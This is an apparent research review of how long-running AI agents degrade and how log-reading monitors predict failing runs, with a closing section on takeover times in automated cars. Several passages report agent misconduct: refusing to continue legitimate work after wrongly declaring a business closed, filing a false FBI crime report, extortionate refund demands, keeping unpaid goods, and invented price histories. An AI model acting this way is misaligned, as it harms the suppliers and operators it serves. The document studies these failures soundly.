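### From a late delivery to a closed business

Most breakdowns began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. In the shortest Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, state drift grew from an error of a few hours. On the morning of the expected arrival date in the supplier's email, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to stock the machine. The attempt failed because the goods were due later that day and were not yet in storage.

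Checking the storage again in the afternoon would have corrected the mistake. Instead, the agent took the error as a sign that the whole system had failed. It also assumed that ten days without sales would end the run, but the limit applied to unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

The daily fee then came out of the agent's account again, correctly, because the simulated business was still open. But the log now contained the closure notices the agent had written. At message 311 the agent listed those notices as facts about the business and complained that the fee was unauthorised. At message 359 it reported the fee to the FBI as a crime. From then on it refused to continue, saying the business no longer existed.

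The agent based each step on its own record, so rereading that record could only reinforce the error. The storage inventory was correct throughout. A harness that compared it with the orders the agent treated as delivered would have found the mismatch at the first failed attempt to stock the machine, before the agent began searching for emergency contacts.

In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. It sent the supplier daily demands for a refund and eventually claimed about $30,900 over a $272.50 order that the supplier had delivered. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, then noticed more than 800 messages later that an email about the delivery was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

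### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down when their context filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history reached its 30,000-token limit. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after reaching the limit, while Haiku stopped 24 days before reaching it. The correlation between the two averages was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input alone could not explain the decline.

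That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that a full context causes breakdowns, because an agent that does little each day will take more days both to fill its context and to reach any failure that depends on the number of steps.

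Changing the limit provides better evidence. GPT-4o mini did better with 10,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 60,000, but its performance still declined over the run, so a long context cannot be the whole explanation. Losing old messages is not a convincing explanation either, because the agent with the smallest limit lost them soonest and still did best. The comparison is rough, though, because each setting had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

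### Newer models and real shops

Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average bank balance of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but the difference is within the published margin of $2,094 for Opus 5.

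The 2025 models used their tools less as the simulation went on. According to Andon Labs, the top models in the new version use theirs at a steady rate all year. This may be partly because the harness now has better tools for notes and reminders. A model's decisions could also get worse over the year even if it keeps using its tools at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

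An owner who monitored only the bank balance could also mistake runs with bad conduct for successes. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating.

Agents have done less well running real shops. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Project Vend because the economic value of AI models depends partly on whether they can work for days or weeks without help. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase made no profit, partly because customers exploited the agent's discounts. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so the improvement cannot be traced to any one of them.

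In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and made Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, its manager. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and some days it ordered too much bread. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that Mona forgot its past orders once they had dropped out of its context. That could explain repeated orders, but not why Mona ordered the tomatoes.

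The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. These results don't necessarily show a loss of competence, since Mona was already ordering badly in its first month. To test for such a loss, Andon Labs could give a fresh copy of the agent the complete order history and compare its next order with Mona's.

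A clearer case of lost state comes from a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that for months Luna gave warnings and arranged training but took no action on the worker's contract. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The question about fit may have influenced the recommendation. But Luna found the policy when told to look, so the policy had remained in storage without affecting its decisions.

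The newest models have also run real businesses, but not for long enough to tell whether an agent gets worse with time. In Andon Labs' latest test, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing.

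### Finding where a memory failed

Luna's policy was in storage, but an agent can also fail to write a fact down, or find it and use it wrongly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates these faults. The agent first answers questions about earlier sessions using its own notes and search. It then answers the same questions with a perfect search of its notes, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history.

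Suppose an agent gets 50% of the answers right unaided, 70% with perfect search and 90% with the original passages. Better search could then add up to 20 points, and better notes up to another 20. The agent gets the remaining 10% wrong even when given the right passages, so no change to its memory would fix those errors.

In about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, accuracy tended to fall over time, at rates that varied with the memory system. Agents often gave fluent, well-formed answers even when their notes no longer contained the value they were asked for. Even with the full history in context, they did especially badly on facts that depend on a series of updates, such as how often a budget had changed. A canary test for a long-running agent should therefore include questions about such facts as well as simple recall.

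### Code that an agent extends itself

The code a programming agent has already written is also part of its state. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 agents worked on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At every stage the agent received new requirements and the code it had written so far, but none of the earlier conversation. Each stage was in effect a planned restart that kept only the files.

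The code still got worse. The researchers measured structural erosion, their term for the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function's score is the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the total score that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. For example, suppose a program has one function with 30 paths and 100 lines, which scores 300, and ten functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each, which together score 200. Its erosion is 60%. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 40 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to about 71%.

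Erosion rose in 77% of the attempts, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Code from 473 human-written projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and less severely. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the code's initial quality but did not slow the deterioration.

Agents also passed fewer tests as the problems went on. The share of stages where the code passed all tests of the features described in the new requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Even GPT-5.5, the best agent, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. Worse code may have caused part of the fall, but later stages may also be harder, and a crash counted as failure for all the remaining stages. Starting some agents at a late stage with clean code would separate these causes. If erosion leads to failures, it would be a convenient warning signal, because a program can measure it without a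 specification of what the code should do.

### Resetting the session and changing the model

A reset can help when the problem lies in the session. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that compaction alone was not enough for a programming agent that ran for tens of hours, because after a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idle loops. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the harness prompted the agent to update its notes, which it could read afterward.

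The paper doesn't report failure rates with and without resets, so this is an observation from practice. The agent may also have had little reason to stay busy, since the harness's default instruction was to keep doing whatever it wanted. In Vending-Bench, removing the daily fee had a similar effect, and GPT-4o mini got stuck waiting for the next day. An operator who sees an agent go idle should check whether it has run out of work before treating the idleness as decay.

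Another possible remedy is to switch to a stronger model, but the new model may pick up the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through sequences of related shopping, travel and web search tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tended to use short product searches, but it used more detailed ones after inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model checked its work less often after inheriting the smaller one's history.

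The table gives the average share of the remaining tasks completed, depending on what the new model received:

| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

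Stronger models did best with summaries of the weaker model's work, but still did worse than with their own history. The weaker model did best with the stronger model's full history. Stronger models generally did worse after a swap even when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so the weaker model's mistakes do not fully explain the loss. The histories could still differ in other ways, such as which wrong item the agent had bought.

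An operator who replaces a failing agent with a better model should therefore summarise the old history first, and restate any standing rules.

### Notes that go out of date

Even a well-kept note becomes wrong when what it describes changes. Huang, Guo and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 20 models and 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces (*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*). The agents could save notes on where things were and which rules applied. At 26 points, the researchers changed something without telling the agents, such as moving a delivery directory but keeping the delivery policy the same.

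They ran every series of tasks twice, once with notes kept from task to task and once with the notes erased after each task. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models:

| Model | Notes erased | Notes kept | First task after a change, notes kept | Required updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7 | 70.6 | 44.8 | 32.4% |
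| Kimi-K3 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 39.4 | 28.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | 74.0 | 39.1 | 24.7% |

Keeping notes roughly tripled the scores. Part of this gain comes from the design, because each task's limited budget discouraged agents from rediscovering everything. Scores on the first task affected by a change were much lower than the series average. Those tasks may also have been harder than average, so the change may not explain the whole difference.

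After that first task, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of the updates it needed. Many agents caught up later, but until then the old entries remained available for the next task. An agent can find the new directory and complete the task but leave the old path in its notes. A monitor that checks only task success would miss this, so monitors should also check whether the agent corrected the note.

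### When carried-over state helps

The gain from keeping notes suggests that operators should not erase an agent's memory as a routine precaution. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in research work. Five agents built machine-learning models for series of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the series, while another started afresh for each task.

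All five agents produced a valid solution sooner when they kept their state, with the largest gain being 9.2 minutes for Kimi K3. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents' best solutions scored an average of 24.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with carried-over state than without it. By the deadline, the average difference had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with carried-over state.

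These trials are consistent with the failures in longer ones. Each series lasted at most a few hours, and no unannounced change made the agents' saved information false. The benefit of carrying state over may depend on both conditions. Occasionally comparing an agent with a fresh copy would show whether its saved state still helps.

### The agent drift index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single score for this kind of decline in systems where several AI agents work together. It divides drift into three categories. In semantic drift, an agent's output gradually departs from the original aim, as when a financial report shifts its emphasis from risks to opportunities. In coordination drift, the agents agree less or duplicate each other's work. In behavioural drift, an agent starts working in ways nobody intended, such as storing intermediate results in the conversation instead of in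 its memory.

The paper's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Measures | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | similarity of answers to equivalent questions; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Tool use | choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to tools | 0.25 |
| Coordination | agreement between agents; messages needed to pass on a task; division of roles | 0.25 |
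| Behavioural limits | length of answers; new kinds of error; human interventions | 0.20 |

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index raises an alarm when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

The paper's much-quoted 42% fall in success is a projection from a simulation, not a measurement of deployed agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows, in which stable systems completed 87.3% of their tasks and drifting ones 50.6%, a difference of 36.7 percentage points, or 42% of the stable systems' rate. The limitations section misleadingly refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, as if Rath had observed real systems.

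Even if the workflows had been real, the figure would not measure the effect of running time, because it compares systems that the index rates as drifting with systems it rates as stable, not the same systems early and late in their runs. Some of the paper's other results are partly circular. For example, drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but the index already counts human interventions as a sign of drift.

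The index could still be useful if tests on real agents supported it, but its design makes some serious failures hard to detect. Each of its 12 measures contributes at most 0.10 to the score, so at least three would have to collapse before a perfectly stable system fell below 0.75. The score also drops whenever the agent departs from its early behaviour, even if it has learned a better method. A stock-ordering agent that keeps using an outdated price list may behave exactly as it did in its first 20 interactions, so the index could rate it as stable while its orders get steadily worse.

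## Tests of monitors that read an AI agent's log

Rath tested the agent drift index only in simulation. Other researchers have tested monitors on tens of thousands of real logs. Most of these monitors estimate the chance that the current run will fail.

### How a monitor scores an unfinished run

A monitor first has to turn the log into numbers. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 measures of visible behaviour, including repeated actions, loops and commands the browser could not carry out. It adds 18 measures that come from asking the agent several times, at the same point, what it intends, what it would do next and what it expects to happen. Disagreement among the answers may mean the agent is unsure, but every check takes several extra model calls. Tool calls that can't be parsed are easier to count because the harness has to reject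 them anyway.

Departure from the user's goal is harder to measure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) includes a measure of how closely each step resembles the task. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score, which combines several such signals and has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. The score is designed never to fall during a conversation, so a long, healthy conversation could build up a high score and might trigger a false alarm if the threshold was chosen on short conversations.

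Some monitors use a small language model instead of hand-picked measures. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives its monitor the step number and the three most recent actions with their results.

Most researchers train monitors on final outcomes, so they label every part of a failed run as "failing", even the early steps that were correct. Pan and colleagues instead start the label at the first serious error that the agent never corrected. An AI judge picks this step, and in 80% of 150 runs its choice was within one step of a human's.

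A failed run may have been recoverable. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed an action or tool result in recorded runs and let the agents continue from that point. When they continued a failed run this way and verified the outcome, the agent succeeded 85.7% of the time, although some of those runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the edit.

Researchers usually set the alarm threshold from the highest score in each successful run, as they do for robot detectors.

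### PrefixGuard

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a monitor on 62,227 runs by 17 kinds of agent. The monitor turns each step into a record of details such as the action, tool and result, and converts the words into numbers. A small network then assigns the step to one of 16 event types, or 32 for command-line work. The network learns these types itself, forming whichever groups help it predict failure. A second network keeps a running summary of earlier events and updates the estimated risk of failure after each step.

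The researchers trained separate versions to predict failure within a set number of steps or at any later point. The table shows the results for failure at any later point, with a target of 10% false alarms. The last column gives the average share of a failed run still to come when the alarm sounded, counting missed failures as zero:

| Test | Average steps per run | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Share of failed run remaining |
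|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9 | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 16 | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 32 | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 37 | 88% | 11% | 62% |

If 62% of a 37-step run remains, that leaves about 23 steps, which is ample warning for software but perhaps only minutes for a person. Versions that predicted failure within three steps gave much less warning. On WebArena, an average of 3.5% of the run remained.

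About 94% of the TerminalBench alarms were correct, but this is partly because two thirds of the runs failed.

Huang and colleagues also condensed the events into small state machines, which let an operator see where a failed run diverged from a successful one. In one pair of runs, two agents tried to help a customer whose phone could not send picture messages. One agent changed the phone's network mode and solved the problem. The other kept repeating repairs without changing the mode, and the alarm sounded at step 13 of 20.

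The researchers also combined the state machine with five rules from a shop's policies and found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs, including refunds to the wrong payment method. A monitor trained only on outcomes learns to classify such runs as healthy.

A serious limitation of PrefixGuard's results is that every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, though in different runs. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, with almost 400 runs of each, so the monitor could have learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

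### FailFast

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested their monitor, FailFast, on tasks it had not seen in training. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with at most 100 steps per run. FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the problem description, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

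Final outcomes alone would give FailFast little information about what happens in the middle of a run, so the researchers replayed each run's commands and counted how many of the tests that a correct fix should pass were already passing. They also trained the monitor on pairs of runs of the same task at a similar stage, one of which later succeeded and one of which failed. In use, FailFast raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. After that, it raises one only when several steps have looked risky.

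The table compares FailFast with a monitor that knows only how many steps the agent has taken. FailFast learned from Qwen3.6-27B's runs, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash show how well that training transfers. The targets are the share of successful runs that the operator is willing to stop by mistake:

| Agent | Monitor | Failures stopped, 5% target | Tokens saved, 5% target | Failures stopped, 25% target | Tokens saved, 25% target |
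|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | FailFast | 30.5% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Step count | 19.8% | 11.4% | 50.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailFast | 22.7% | 16.0% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Step count | 17.8% | 12.0% | 32.5% | 30.2% |

A simple count of steps achieves more than half of FailFast's savings in every case, because failed runs tend to be longer.

The savings figures also don't account for the successful runs that the monitor stopped. Of Qwen's 500 test runs, 333 succeeded and 167 failed. At the 5% target, FailFast stopped 51 of the failures and 16 of the successes, which cut the tokens used per solved task by about 16%. At the 25% target, it stopped 114 failures and 80 successes. This cut the tokens used per solved task by a third, but the agent solved a quarter fewer tasks.

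### Visible actions and internal activity

If an operator runs the model on its own computers, a monitor can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop. In the first round of interaction, a score based on visible behaviour was barely better than chance, while a simple classifier using the activations was already at least as accurate as the behavioural score ever became.

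Ruan and colleagues placed a check after each of the first six rounds and chose the thresholds so that about 90% of successful runs would pass all six. This reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and the task. To be 95% confident that a monitor stops at most 1% of successful runs, an operator needs to test it on 299 successful runs without it stopping any of them.

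Their visible score was deliberately simple, with five measures such as the length of the log and the number of error messages. Pan and colleagues' larger set of visible measures matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. Some of the alternatives used the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but none used its activations, so the two studies do not conflict.

StopLoss needs only the text of the log, so it can be used with closed models, whose vendors rarely provide activations. On SWE-bench Verified, it let 99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failures, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it stopped no failures. Claude Opus 5, judging the same logs, caught 32% of the failures, but its fees came to $127 and the cost per solved task rose by a third.

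StopLoss also shows how badly a threshold can transfer to new tasks. Liang and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs on the calibration tasks. On a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold stopped 28% of Luna's successful runs. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, so an operator who looked only at cost would have thought the threshold was working well.

Dubey's monitor needs no examples of failure. It learns to predict the next step in healthy runs, then uses a CUSUM to add up how far each new step departs from the prediction. Across nine sets of real runs, mostly with failures that Dubey introduced on purpose, the detection rate depended on the kind of failure:

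| Kind of failure | Share detected, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a tool | 0–20% |

The monitor detected 66 to 86% of departures from the goal in four of the five sets that contained them. But when failures arose naturally, it ranked runs no better than chance.

The monitor's standard for healthy behaviour was also specific to one model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same work, the AUROC was 0.53 and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. An operator who updates the model behind a long-running agent will therefore probably need to recalibrate the monitor too.

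A plain program did better than the learned monitor on tasks with a checkable answer. It used the tool results the agent had received to recalculate each total the agent reported. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. The check works only if someone can specify in advance how to derive the answer.

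Even a good detector may leave little time to intervene. Dubey analysed a public collection of 771 failed runs and found that 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more.

### Learned rules with error guarantees

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presented a monitor called LeBet whose rules a person can read. A search program builds the rules from yes-or-no conditions, such as "the tool call failed" or "the agent has done this before". A rule matches when all its conditions are true. In the test, the program chose seven rules from 5,356 candidate conditions.

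LeBet, like e-detectors, treats evidence as money won by betting. The evidence starts at 1. With the settings used in the test, LeBet multiplies it by about 1.065 at each step where any rule matches and by about 0.768 at each step where none does. It stops the run if the evidence reaches 100.

The evidence takes at least 73 steps to reach 100, even if a rule matches at every step, so LeBet cannot stop a shorter run. A good start also delays the alarm, because the evidence has no lower limit. If no rule matches during the first 50 steps and one matches at every step after that, the alarm comes after another 281 steps. CUSUM's reset would avoid this delay.

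Chen and colleagues prove limits on the chances of stopping a good run and of missing a bad one. They assume that future successful runs statistically resemble past ones, that the same is true of failures, and that leaving one run out of the training data would seldom change the monitor's behaviour much. The first assumption could fail for an agent whose behaviour changes over months.

On 120 programming tasks with a small model, LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It reduced token use by 34% overall and by about 24% per solved task. Because only 22 runs would have succeeded, the true share of such runs that it stops by mistake could be from about 3% to 35%.

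### Recognising a hard task or a failing run

A monitor can score well without detecting anything about the current run, because agents fail some tasks much more often than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two tasks from Django, a tool for building websites. An agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once.

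Suppose a predictor never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. The AUROC compares each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and have the same score. Each tie counts as half, which adds 9.
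- In one pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50, so the predictor gives an operator no help in deciding whether to stop the current attempt.

When a test covers hundreds of tasks, pairs of runs from the same task barely affect the overall score. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, less than 0.07% of pairs came from the same task. A predictor that used only how often each task had failed scored 0.945 on 80,036 programming runs.

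The researchers then compared successes and failures of the same model on the same task. Early in a run, the monitors they tested scored between about 0.50 and 0.55. One of these, their reconstruction of a published monitor, scored 0.81 overall on complete runs, in line with the published result, but 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Classifiers that read the model's activations averaged 0.51.

That last result challenges Ruan and colleagues' finding that activations predict failure from the first round. They tested their classifiers on new tasks, but activations could also indicate that a new task is hard. Their models and tasks were different, so their classifiers may have detected something about each run beyond the task's difficulty. They ran every task four or eight times, so comparing runs of the same task could settle the question.

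Prediction improves later in a run. Among programming runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Across 17 models, AUROC was also higher for weaker agents, at 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Stronger agents may make fewer obvious mistakes, such as loops, so their remaining failures look more like competent work. If so, monitors trained on older agents will become less useful as agents improve.

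To find out how accurate a monitor would need to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. Choosing tasks with a good chance of success per token worked well. Adding a real monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not help. With artificial monitors of known accuracy, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. On a second set of tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

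These thresholds assume the goal is to save computation. A less accurate monitor might be worth using if a failed run could delete a customer's data. But a monitor at 0.50 raises alarms on good and bad attempts at a task equally often, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Its estimate of a task's difficulty is more useful before the work starts, when an operator can still give the task to a person or a stronger model.

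FailFast, published two months earlier, partly answers this criticism. Each of its training pairs contains two runs of the same task, so difficulty cannot explain which run failed, and it waits 20 steps before raising an alarm. It caught 30.5% of failures with its full input, 26.3% without the problem description, and 22.8% without the recent steps. The recent steps therefore help it detect failures, although they can also indicate that a task is hard.

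Wang and colleagues do not report an AUROC within tasks, which would measure this directly. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained their own monitor only on comparisons within tasks, its AUROC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. They suggest that FailFast does better because it acts later and uses test progress. That is plausible, but acting later means the alarm comes after the agent has used a fifth of its allowed steps.

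### When an alarm spoils a good run

An accurate prediction of failure can still do harm if the response disrupts the agent. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. The success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39% on a question-answering test, and from 47% to 17% or less on a test of general assistant tasks. The success rates of two other models fell much less, and one of them did not fall at all on the question-answering test with the mildest form of intervention.

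Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a trial of 50 household tasks in a simulator, another model failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes but caused about 56% of the successes to fail. The success rate therefore rose by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. At those rates, intervention helps only an agent that fails more than 82% of its tasks. Some of the lost successes were probably due to chance, since an agent may get a different result when it repeats a task without intervention.

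Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of this size before switching on any automatic response. They estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, because their agents coped poorly with interruptions. Their AUROC also pools steps from 21 test tasks, so part of the monitor's accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks. A monitor that does this would also interrupt good attempts at hard tasks.

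Advice from a stronger model can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 correct agents as they worked, the share of tasks solved rose by 4.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter agent and fell by 3.2 points for a 27-billion-parameter agent.

Restarting an agent instead of advising it avoids confusing it, but can throw away good work. At FailFast's 25% target, restarting Qwen3.6-27B from scratch barely changed its success rate, which was 66.8% compared with 66.6% without restarts. More than a quarter of the good runs that FailFast had stopped by mistake failed on the second attempt. When the new run could inspect the old run's code changes and choose whether to use them, only 9% of these second attempts failed, and the overall success rate rose to 71.8%. This approach used 44% more tokens than running each task once.

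Interventions also work better when they respond to a specific fault. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that identifies the problem, such as a loop or an unsupported claim, and retrieves advice that worked on similar problems. They copied the agent's state at 200 points where the system triggered an intervention, then ran one copy with the advice and one without it. The copy with the advice scored better in 74 cases, the same in 101 and worse in 25. Because both copies started from the same point, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result.

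In a simulated web shop, intervening without checking whether the agent needed help lowered the average reward from 0.170 to 0.136, while the full system raised it to 0.468.

Dubey had similar success with exact checks. When a check failed, the harness took the agent back to the last step where it had gathered facts and reran it from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for just trying again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%.

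### Short runs and long jobs

Most of these tests use single tasks that take an agent minutes or hours. PrefixGuard's runs average between 9 and 37 steps, FailFast's stop at 100 and LeBet's at 500. The tests therefore measure how well a monitor predicts failure, not whether it detects a gradual loss of competence. Even an AUROC computed within each task compares separate attempts, usually by an agent that starts afresh each time, rather than the same agent in its first and tenth weeks.

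Many of the monitors also read too little of the log to detect slow change. StopLoss reads three steps and FailFast reads eight. Training monitors on final outcomes is also a problem, because an agent that orders parts indefinitely never reaches one.

An operator could treat each order as a separate run, whose outcome is known once the parts arrive. The operator could then run a fresh copy of the agent on the same orders and compare the two agents' failure rates and monitor scores. If the old agent fails more often but the monitor's scores for it are no higher, the monitor cannot detect that form of decay, even if it predicts failure well on short tasks.

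## Studies and rules on handing control back to people

An alarm about a failing agent prevents harm only if a person or another program responds in time. Researchers have studied the human response most closely in automated cars, which may drive for long stretches and then ask a person to take over.

### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator read a newspaper or monitored the automation until it asked them to take over. There was no danger, and they could take their time. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels between about 60 and 800 metres in that time. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. Eriksson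 warned that giving people only seven seconds, a figure from studies of emergencies, could make them swerve or brake harshly when there was no emergency.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the second time, but a person who supervises a reliable agent may go months without such practice.

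Each of those 520 figures is a group average, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, a seven-second warning would be more than twice the average but still too short in about 2% of handbacks.

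Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Takeover times on the road can be shorter, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers' test drivers are probably watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would respond.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

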